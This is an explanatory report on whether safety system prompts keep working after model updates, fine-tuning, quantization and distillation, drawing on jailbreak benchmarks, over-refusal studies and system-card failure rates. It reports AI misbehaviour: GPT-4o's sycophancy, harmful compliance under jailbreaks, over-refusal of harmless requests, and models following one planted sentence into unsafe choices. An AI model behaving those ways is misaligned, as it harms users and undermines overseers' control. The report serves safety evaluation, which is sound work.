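# Do prompt-based safety fixes survive model updates, quantization and fine-tuning?

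## What a prompt-based safety fix is and what it means for one to survive

A prompt-based safety fix is text, such as an instruction, a reminder or a worked example, that someone adds to a language model's input to stop the model from behaving unsafely. The fix does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. So the deployer, the organisation that runs the model in a product whether or not it trained the model, can write a fix in an afternoon and remove it just as quickly.

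The model rarely stays the same for long. Its developer releases a newer version, or the deployer trains it further, compresses it to save memory or replaces it with a smaller model trained to imitate it. The safety text often carries over word for word. Whether it still works depends on how it affects a model and on what counts as working.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

Many fixes sit in the system prompt, the text that a deployer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The safety prompt is the part of the input meant to prevent unsafe behaviour. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running models, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The system prompt has its own field in a programmer's code, but a chat template, which comes with the model,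 combines it with the other messages into one such sequence. The template typically puts one marker before the deployer's text, another before the user's question and a third at the end, where the model's reply begins. In the guide's example, the system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate, and the model answers a question about eating helicopters in that style. Nothing in the software enforces this instruction, which is only part of the text that the model continues.

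The markers differ from model to model, even between two models tuned from the same base. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the template for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 puts the system text at the front with no marker to identify it. Google's Gemma 3 has no system role, and its template pastes the text into the user's turn, according to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that the templates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models include default system prompts. So a deployer who switches models may send a different sequence of tokens even if the safety prompt is unchanged.

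A model gives the system text special weight only because it was trained to. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models often treated a developer's system prompt as no more important than text from untrusted users, and proposed training them to rank the system prompt higher. Mu and colleagues compare this ranking to privilege in computing, except that it isn't programmed. Models learn it unevenly from examples and rewards.

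Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how consistently models follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, and put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. All eight models followed a rule at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the rules clashed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model. Three of the eight gave a rule less weight when it was in the system prompt than when both rules were in the user's message.

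Putting a policy in the system role can make a model less likely to follow it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, sent identical policies to 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), either in the system or developer message or as a labelled message from the user. In tasks about which tool to call or where to save a file, every model in every setting followed a conflicting instruction over the policy more often when the policy was in the system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The policies behind these results were harmless rules about formats and tools, so the results bear on whether a model obeys its system prompt, which a safety prompt depends on, but not on whether it refuses dangerous requests.

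### Three kinds of fix

A general safety prompt describes the conduct the deployer wants and leaves the model to apply that description to individual cases. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one that begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant" and then instructs the model to refuse harmful requests politely but firmly. Longer versions list the kinds of content to avoid.

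A self-reminder is a short note added to the user's message. The version in *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) asks the model to be responsible and adds that it "should not generate harmful or misleading content". The paper's note for Llama 2 addresses the model as Llama-2, but its note for Mistral-7B addresses the model as ChatGPT. Some versions put the note before the user's message. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which still uses the self-reminder as a baseline, puts it after the message, near the end of the input.

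In an in-context defence, the deployer inserts an invented exchange before the real one instead of stating a rule. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), the invented user asks for a bomb-making tutorial and the invented assistant declines, explaining that this is illegal and dangerous. The real user's question comes next, and the model tends to follow the invented assistant's example.

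Wang and colleagues tested a general safety prompt with and without three example refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, which they wrapped in six jailbreaks (wordings that people use to get around a model's safety training). Adding the examples raised the share of safe replies from 94.6% to 99.1% on Qwen-7B-Chat, but lowered it from 90.8% to 77.6% on Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The paper's main claim is that examples strengthen this kind of prompt, but the average effect over its four test sets is slightly negative, with a wide spread, so the result probably depends on the model.

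### What can change underneath

Four kinds of change matter most for a deployer who keeps the prompt and alters the model:

- A version update replaces the model with its developer's next release. Training data, training methods and size may all differ at once, and the deployer often cannot tell which did.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, such as a company's own support conversations. It moves the weights, and the model's response to the safety prompt may move with them.
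- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Nobody teaches the model anything new; the numbers just become coarser.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and it may or may not pick up the teacher's response to a system prompt.

### The effect of a fix and the level of safety

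Let the harmful compliance rate be the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. (Many papers call it the attack success rate.) Write r₀ for the rate without the safety prompt and r₁ for the rate with it, on the same model and the same requests. The effect of the fix is then

E = r₀ − r₁

Suppose a deployer's model carries out 10% of harmful requests without the prompt and 2% with it, so the prompt's effect is 8 percentage points. After a change to the model, the rates are 30% and 10%, and the effect is 20 points. By this measure, the fix works two and a half times as well as before. But users only encounter the model with the prompt in place, and that failure rate has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%. The share of failures that the prompt prevents has also fallen, from 80% to 67%.

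A fix can therefore survive in two senses. Its effect survives if E is still about as large on the changed model, and the safety level survives if r₁ is still about as low. In the hypothetical case, the effect survives easily but the safety level does not. The effect can also vanish while safety improves. If a new version carries out 1% of harmful requests with or without the prompt, the prompt has become redundant, but users are safer than before.

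Real figures show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues report the share of safe replies with and without their general safety prompt, under the six jailbreaks. Subtracting from 100% gives the unsafe shares:

| Model | Without prompt (r₀) | With prompt (r₁) | Effect (E, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 4.5% | 9.0 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 5.4% | 15.6 |
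| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 48.0% | 9.2% | 38.8 |

The effect E rises in the same order as r₀, partly because a prompt can only prevent failures that would otherwise have happened. A large E may therefore reflect a poor model as much as a good prompt. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode has the largest E in the table but also the highest remaining failure rate, nearly eight times that of the same model with reasoning off. Switching modes is not one of the four changes above, but a deployer who looked only at E after any of those changes would also miss a high remaining failure rate.

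Many studies of changed models report only r₀, how often the model refuses harmful requests without a safety prompt, before and after the change. This is useful evidence about the model itself, but it doesn't determine r₁. In the table, Qwen3-8B has a higher r₀ than Llama 2 and a much lower r₁.

A fix must also be judged by how much over-refusal it causes, meaning how often the model declines harmless requests, because a prompt that told the model to refuse everything would bring r₁ to zero and make the product useless. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, tests for over-refusal with harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of these tests. When the team left such cases out of a training run, the average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974,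 while the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Those changes came from training, but an overly strict prompt can also increase safety while reducing helpfulness, and a prompt that used to be mild may do the same after the model changes.

Lower accuracy is another drawback, along with refusals. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text, and adding any system message lowered accuracy on the underlying task in every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 83.1 to 52.4.

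### How reliably models follow system prompts to begin with

A fix can only survive a change if it worked beforehand, and the early measurements were discouraging. Mu and colleagues built a benchmark, RealGuardrails, on 14 system prompts adapted from assistants published on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Each prompt contains guardrails, which they define as rules that a grader can mark as kept or broken. One prompt sets up an assistant that must only write sales emails, and the test user asks it for an email to Apple's Tim Cook about cancelling a TV subscription. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

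The team wrote 239 such cases by hand. Some fit the system prompt and some plainly conflict with it, but none uses an attacker's tricks. Another 504 cases include 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. GPT-4o graded the replies, and on a sample of 134 it agreed with the researchers' marks 94% of the time. GPT-4o itself passed 65% of the handwritten cases and 55% of the distractor cases, while o3-mini, an early reasoning model, passed 83% and 82%.

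In a separate stress test, the researchers gave models between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules for a text-adventure game, with no conflicts or attacks. Every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules increased. The real prompts in their collection averaged about five rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, with 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. By 80 rules, none of its five models produced an answer that followed every rule.

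Mu and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness through training. They took 1,850 other real system prompts, generated roughly ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on good replies mixed with other chat data. This step alone raised the handwritten score only slightly, from 47% to 51%, and cut the distractor score from 62% to 29%. A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse replies, raised the scores to 67% and 81% respectively. The final model beat GPT-4o mini on all five of the paper's main benchmarks. Training can evidently make a model much better or much worse at following its system prompt.

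These scores are out of date for current models. On the same two sets of cases, Guo and colleagues measured 82% and 88% for GPT-5-Mini, and 89% and 95% after extra training on conflicts between system, developer and user instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), the broadest recent survey, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over topics, data disclosure, tool use and similar matters. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.1%, while the open-weight Qwen 3 235B reached 60.4%. Good models now follow such rules most of the time, but a deployer who switches models can still see compliance fall by a third or more.

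Wording also matters, but its effect depends on the model, so an edit that a deployer has tuned on one model can be wrong for the next. McCauley and colleagues raised the average pass rate on a shared set of cases from 78.3% to 93.2% by adding clauses that reject attempts to override the rule. They then added a required scripted refusal. Qwen 3 235B improved again, from 70.6% to 82.0%, but DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Passing at this stage required using the scripted words as well as following the rule, so part of DeepSeek's drop may reflect missing script wording.

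Guo and colleagues found something similar with add-ons to a single model. Repeating the system rule after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. They also tried add-ons on the version with extra training, where some were prompts and others were second models that checked the output. These improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and a few made the model less robust.

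## Three views: a stopgap, a portable safeguard, or a new system to test each time

Researchers and companies expect different things of a safety prompt when the underlying model changes. Some treat the prompt as a stopgap for a fault that should be fixed in training. Others see it as the part of a safety system that carries over from one model to the next. A third group treats the prompt and model as a single system that must be retested whenever either changes. This grouping is an interpretation of what they have written. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published material that supports all three views.

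### A stopgap for a fault that belongs in training

One view treats a safety prompt as a stopgap. If a model misbehaves because of how its developer trained it, the lasting repair is to train it differently, and a prompt can compensate for the fault in the meantime. Nobody should want the prompt to survive for long, because a better-trained version would make it redundant.

The best-documented example is a harmless habit whose mechanism the developer traced step by step. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

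Mentions of goblins increased with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT then offered that ran on its own system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern.

Training explained more of the habit. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company attributes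 this to a feedback loop in which answers written by a model with the habit become training examples and strengthen the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, rules out mentioning goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

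The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again. Its account doesn't include the rate of creature mentions with and without the instruction, so the size of the effect, E, is unknown.

OpenAI had used a prompt in the same way a year earlier, for a fault that did raise safety concerns. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. It did not rely on the prompt as the repair, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

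In a 2024 interview, Anthropic's Amanda Askell called system prompts a "less robust but faster" way of solving problems (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). For example, Claude had picked up a habit in training of opening replies with "Certainly", so Anthropic added a rule against the word to its system prompt, then deleted the rule once better training had removed the habit.

Drew Breunig found the same cycle when he compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*. The older prompt contained small corrections, such as a procedure for counting the letters in a word. None of these are in the newer prompt, but Claude 4 still avoided the letter-counting mistake when he tried it. He inferred that Anthropic had trained the corrections into the model. The newer prompt also has a new line against flattery, which he attributed to OpenAI's trouble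 with GPT-4o.

In those prompts, the safety rules against serious harm grew, while corrections for quirks were added and later removed. Claude 3.7's prompt ruled out help with biological and nuclear weapons, and Claude 4's added a long passage on malicious code.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a later, much deeper cut, in which the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its coding evaluations showed no measurable loss. But Anthropic had written some of its strongest guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and coding scores measure those indirectly at best.

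The stopgap view suits a company that trains its own models. A deployer who rents a model can't put a repair into the next training run and may not know when the developer will, so a "temporary" prompt can stay in place for years.

### The portable part of the safety stack

A deployer in that position has good reason to value a safeguard whose wording stays the same when fine-tuning or a new version changes the weights. Staff who know nothing about machine learning can read it, and an engineer can correct it within minutes of an incident.

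Claims like these are common in research. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and grouped their claims about system-level instructions under eight goals, including accessibility, stability and security. The papers that favour prompts describe them as a way to adjust a model's constraints without retraining it, and one says that developers can "instantly govern model behaviour by editing" them.

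Vendors make a similar case. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* lists deployers' ability to customise and improve the instructions as a key advantage over safety filters, and tells deployers to test them. Mistral, a French developer, went further and supplied the text. Its *Safe Prompt* describes a setting that places the same four sentences before any conversation, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." This is the simplest form of portability, with one text used for many models, although Mistral's documentation now lists the feature as deprecated.

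A safety prompt might even become more effective as models improve. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes the company's documentation as calling Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "more responsive to the system prompt than previous models". According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.7. This guidance suggests that newer models follow prompts more closely, but it doesn't include rates of harmful compliance, so it doesn't show that a particular safety prompt prevents more harm.

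Greater obedience has drawbacks too. Anthropic's documentation warns that forceful wording, written to make older models use a tool often enough, may make newer ones use it too often. A strict safety prompt could plausibly increase over-refusal for the same reason. Obedient models also follow bad instructions. In *History Anchors* (2026), adding one sentence that told four leading models to stay consistent with earlier harmful actions raised their rate of unsafe choices from 0% to between 91% and 98%.

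Better evidence for portability comes from an experiment that gave the same prompts to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. They wrote each prompt in a vague version, an explicit version and one that was explicit and also set a default for uncertain cases.

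They then separated two things that a refusal rate mixes together: how well a model's refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and how willing it is to refuse at all. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are

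d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the refusals fall more accurately on harmful requests. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

All 13 models had a lower c with prompts about refusing (average 0.302) than with prompts about answering directly (0.553). More specific wording also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a default. The effect therefore had the same direction in models from several developers, as it would have to if the safeguard is portable. The evidence is weaker for the three commercial models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open-weight ones. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 69% of the 105 replies checked.

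### Prompting compared with safety training

Safety prompts would be more than a stopgap if they could match safety training. A student in a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether they can by comparing two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety training, received safety prompts. RealSafe-R1-8B had been trained further to refuse harmful requests.

The student wrote three system prompts. The minimal one was a few sentences about being helpful, honest and harmless, another listed eight principles, and the longest gave about thirty lines of operational rules. The student tested each model in eight setups, covering every combination of the prompts as well as no prompt. Each run used 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that looked suspicious (50 of them especially difficult) and 100 general knowledge and reasoning questions. The student ran everything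 three times with fresh samples.

Each prompt made the first model refuse harmful requests much more often. The best setups came within 5% of the safety-trained model's refusal rate. They also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, about half as many of the difficult ones and a tenth to a fifth as many of the ordinary ones.

The comparison makes the prompts look better than they would against a better safety-trained model, because RealSafe refused 98 to 100% of the difficult harmless requests and was easy to beat on over-refusal. The two models also differed in more than their safety training, since one was distilled into Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other into Meta's Llama 3.1. There were three runs, with large variation between them, and the student did no significance tests. A limit on answer length often cut DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B off before it could finish, which made the comparison of general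 ability unreliable.

The experiment supports the narrower but still useful claim that, on a model with little safety training, a prompt of a few sentences can recover most of the refusals that one training method produced. Neither model was altered afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompts would keep working after such a change.

A follow-up on three commercial models addresses that question more closely. Safety prompts made GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The wording that caused the fewest refusals of difficult harmless requests was the list of principles on GPT-4o and Claude, but the operational rules on Gemini. The minimal prompt, which had made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, had no such effect on these models.

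### One system, to test again after every change

The rate that matters to users, r₁, depends on both the prompt and the model, so testing one pair does not measure the rate for another, even if they share a prompt or a model. Those who take the third view conclude that changing either one invalidates the earlier tests.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that system prompts give "weak guarantees" and that their effects may differ even within one model family. They want developers to repeat tests for unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals after each update to the prompt or the setting in which it runs. Their review found that papers often describe a prompt's effects as dependent on the model, the subject area and small changes of wording.

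The review also found little sign of this in regulation. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give evaluators the system prompt, but they do not have to log changes to the prompt or re-evaluate the model after each one.

Developers' advice sometimes supports this view. In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI tells customers to retune their prompts for the model rather than treat it as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job and testing from there. It makes an exception for safety rules, where it still recommends words such as "always" and "never".

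The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to separate the two parts. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI first blamed a system message with unintended effects and said the company had found an "antidote" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). The old message had told the model to adapt to the user's tone. A few days later, OpenAI's fuller account attributed the problem to several training changes that had probably combined to weaken the reward signal that limited sycophancy. The message may have worsened the sycophancy in that model when it would not have done so in another.

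Gupta and Tanwisuth's results give this view its best quantitative support. Prompts changed how readily models refused but hardly changed how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones, which depended overwhelmingly on the model. Average d′, which measures this ability, was 2.36 for vague prompts and 2.41 for the most specific ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The formulas show what that means for a deployer who keeps the prompt but changes the model. The first two rows below use a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, with the average c for each type of prompt. The third row is for a hypothetical replacement model that is worse at telling requests apart, assuming, generously, that the prompt produces the same c.

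| Model and prompt | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, told to answer directly | 2.4 | 0.553 | 74% | 4% |
| Original, told to refuse unsafe requests | 2.4 | 0.302 | 82% | 7% |
| Replacement, told to refuse unsafe requests | 1.5 | 0.302 | 67% | 15% |

With the same prompt and the same willingness to refuse, the replacement model lets through more harmful requests and refuses twice as many harmless ones. Assuming equal willingness to refuse is generous, because that willingness (c) also varied more between models than between types of prompt. These shares count only outright refusals, so a reply that offers a safe alternative to a harmful request counts against the model even though it does no harm.

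Theory is little help in predicting such results. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which proposes a mathematical description of how a safety instruction affects a model, calls the mechanism "poorly understood" and says that engineers adjust the wording by trial and error. If they can't calculate how a prompt will affect a model with new weights, they have to test it.

Still, "voids" is too strong. All 13 models became more willing to refuse when told to, so a test on one model gives some evidence about the next. If every change made earlier results worthless, a deployer would have to start again after correcting a typo. It is more reasonable to treat an old result as a forecast, and to trust it less the larger the change. On this reading, Anthropic's remark that Opus 4.8 works well with its predecessor's prompts is compatible with OpenAI's advice to start afresh with GPT-5.5, because some updates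 change more than others.

### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about what happens to r₀, r₁ and E, and measurements could settle it. For a new version, the stopgap view predicts that the developer will train the fault away, so r₀ will fall and the prompt will have fewer failures left to prevent. But a fault can also grow from one version to the next, as the goblins did. The portable view predicts that the same prompt will keep preventing a similar share of the remaining failures. If the prompt and model are one system, the results should vary widely, and old tests should be of little help in predicting which prompts will work well.

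Fine-tuning is a problem for the portable view because it changes the model's weights, which also store the model's tendency to obey the prompt. A fix may therefore survive or fail depending on details such as whether the training examples included the safety prompt.

Ferrara, in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues against assuming that a fix survives compression just because compression teaches the model nothing new. He treats compression as a change to the deployed system and wants developers to re-evaluate quantized models for bias in long, open-ended answers as well as on the short tests the models already pass. His concern is bias in the model itself. Whether a safety prompt loses its effect has to be measured separately.

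Distillation could provide the most direct evidence that prompt-based fixes are a stopgap. Askell said that a developer can distil any behaviour a system prompt produces back into the model, which would make the prompt unnecessary.

All of this matters less if nobody notices a failure. OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o had generally looked good, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Outsiders know even less. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and none of it let a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system users reach. A deployer who doesn't know the model has changed has no reason to retest the prompt.

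## Model updates: the same instruction on successive versions

The best public evidence on how well a safety prompt works after a model update comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each new model. The 2026 cards give many safety results twice. One figure comes from the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, with no system prompt. The other comes from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, with its system prompt. The two figures approximate r₀ and r₁ and are available for successive models.

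They are only close because Anthropic edits the claude.ai prompt when it launches models, and other safeguards have changed between tests too.

### Single requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a prompt that makes up for faults in training. Both are the same model, but Fable 5, the general release, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 was released without them to a small group of vetted partners. In tests, the model had become worse at conversations about suicide and self-harm and showed weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic judged these issues "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt" and said it was working on them in training for future releases.

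The broadest test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Each harmful request is a single message, and the score is the share of replies that did not help with the harm. A second set of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects measures over-refusal. In June, Fable 5 scored 96.94% without a system prompt and 98.51% on claude.ai. Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% and 98.79%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.71% and 98.29%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the test on newer models. Subtracting the scores from 100% gives the failure rates:

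| Model | Card | No prompt (r₀) | claude.ai (r₁) | Share of failures prevented | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | June | 2.29% | 1.71% | 25% | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| Opus 4.8 | June | 2.54% | 1.21% | 52% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Fable 5 | June | 3.06% | 1.49% | 51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
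| Opus 5 | September | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | September | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% | 0.00% | 0.34% |

Without a prompt, the newer model in each line failed more often than its predecessor. The failure rate rose from 2.29% to 3.33% for Sonnet, from 2.54% to 3.66% for Opus and from 3.06% to 5.33% for Fable. On claude.ai, Sonnet improved, Opus did slightly worse and Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5 to within a hundredth of a point in the September test. A company using these models through the API with no safety prompt would have seen more failures after each upgrade, while claude.ai users would have seen little change.

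Anthropic revises its test sets from time to time, so small differences between the two cards mean little. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is more reliable because both figures appear in the same card and it is well outside the margins of error.

Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the Fable 5.1 replies that failed discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. The 5.33% therefore includes replies that would not count as dangerous help in the everyday sense, though the same strict grading applies to every row.

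With the prompt, on claude.ai, every model refused harmless requests more often. Given equal numbers of harmful and harmless test requests, the claude.ai setting prevented about 14 harmful replies for each extra needless refusal on Fable 5.1, nearly three on Sonnet 5 and about one on Sonnet 4.6. Real traffic contains far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so this ratio would be much lower in actual use.

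### Long conversations

The prompt made a bigger difference in conversations with several messages. For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and a Claude model plays the user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. The figures below, from the same two cards, are the shares of conversations that failed.

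| Model | Card | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | June | 26% | 18% | 8% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | June | 39% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| Fable 5 | June | 42% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 37% | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Opus 5 | September | 31% | 10% | 14% | 1% |
| Fable 5 | September | 42% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
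| Fable 5.1 | September | 40% | 6% | 16% | 0% |

On self-harm, Fable 5 failed in 42% of conversations without the prompt and 4% with it. On single messages, the same model without a prompt gave a harmless reply 99.34% of the time. A deployer who tested an upgrade only with single messages would therefore have concluded that the model was safe on self-harm.

These samples are small. The Fable results and their margins of error are consistent with a test of about 50 conversations, which would make 4% two bad conversations and 6% three. The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai is too small to be meaningful. The drop from around 40% to single figures on both versions is far too large to be chance.

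Sonnet 4.6 is the exception in the child safety columns. It failed 8% of conversations without a prompt and 15% on claude.ai, so the effect of the fix, E, was minus 7 points. The margins of error just touch, so the difference could still be due to chance. Anthropic gives no reason for the result. Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 12% without a prompt to 4% on claude.ai. If both results are real, the claude.ai prompt raised the failure rate on one version and lowered it on the next, although the two versions may well have had different prompts.

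The benefit also varied by subject. In the September test on elections, the differences with and without the prompt were all within the margins of error. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 90% of conversations without the prompt and 88% with it, Sonnet 5 in 91% and 87%, and Fable 5 in 88% and 93%. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, or helped before establishing what the user wanted, and that the default prompt only partly corrected this.

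### The comparison that is missing

None of these results come from testing a fixed prompt. Before the June launch, Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai prompt to address faults that its testers had just found in the new model, and it did so again before the September launch. Willison noticed other additions to the prompt for Fable 5.1, including an instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise". This style rule could also have reduced the failure rate, since Anthropic's graders were marking replies down for unnecessary detail. The older models may have had older prompts, so Sonnet 4.6's weak results could come from a prompt that nobody had revised for the faults being tested.

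Other safeguards changed too. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on. These are separate programs that detect forbidden topics, and when one was triggered on claude.ai, Opus 4.8 answered the request instead. Some of the replies behind the June figure may therefore have come from Opus 4.8. The September tests ran without the additional production safeguards.

A little notation shows what a deployer would need to know. Let r(m, p) be the failure rate of model m with prompt p. Suppose that m is the old model and n the new one, and that p is the old prompt and q the revised one. The published change from one launch to the next is then

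r(n, q) − r(m, p) = [r(n, p) − r(m, p)] + [r(n, q) − r(n, p)]

The difference r(n, p) − r(m, p) is the change in the rate when a deployer upgrades the model and keeps the same prompt, and r(n, q) − r(n, p) is the further change when the developer revises the prompt for the new model. The cards give only the sum of the two. The rate fell by about one percentage point, from 1.49% for Fable 5 in June to 0.47% for Fable 5.1 in September, but the rate for Fable 5.1 with the June prompt is unknown. It could be as low as 0.47% or several times higher.

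Fable 5's rate on claude.ai fell from 1.49% in the June card to 0.46% in the September card, while its rate without a prompt was 3.06% in both. The weights had presumably stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the prompt, the other safeguards or changes to the test. If a revised prompt was the main cause, then prompt edits rather than the new model account for roughly the whole gain between the two launches. This would mean that instructions written for later models also work on an earlier one, but deployers need to know whether old instructions work on a later model.

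### Following single instructions from one model to the next

Anthropic's descriptions of particular edits are sometimes more informative than the totals, because they show which faults disappeared from the weights and which still needed instructions in the prompt.

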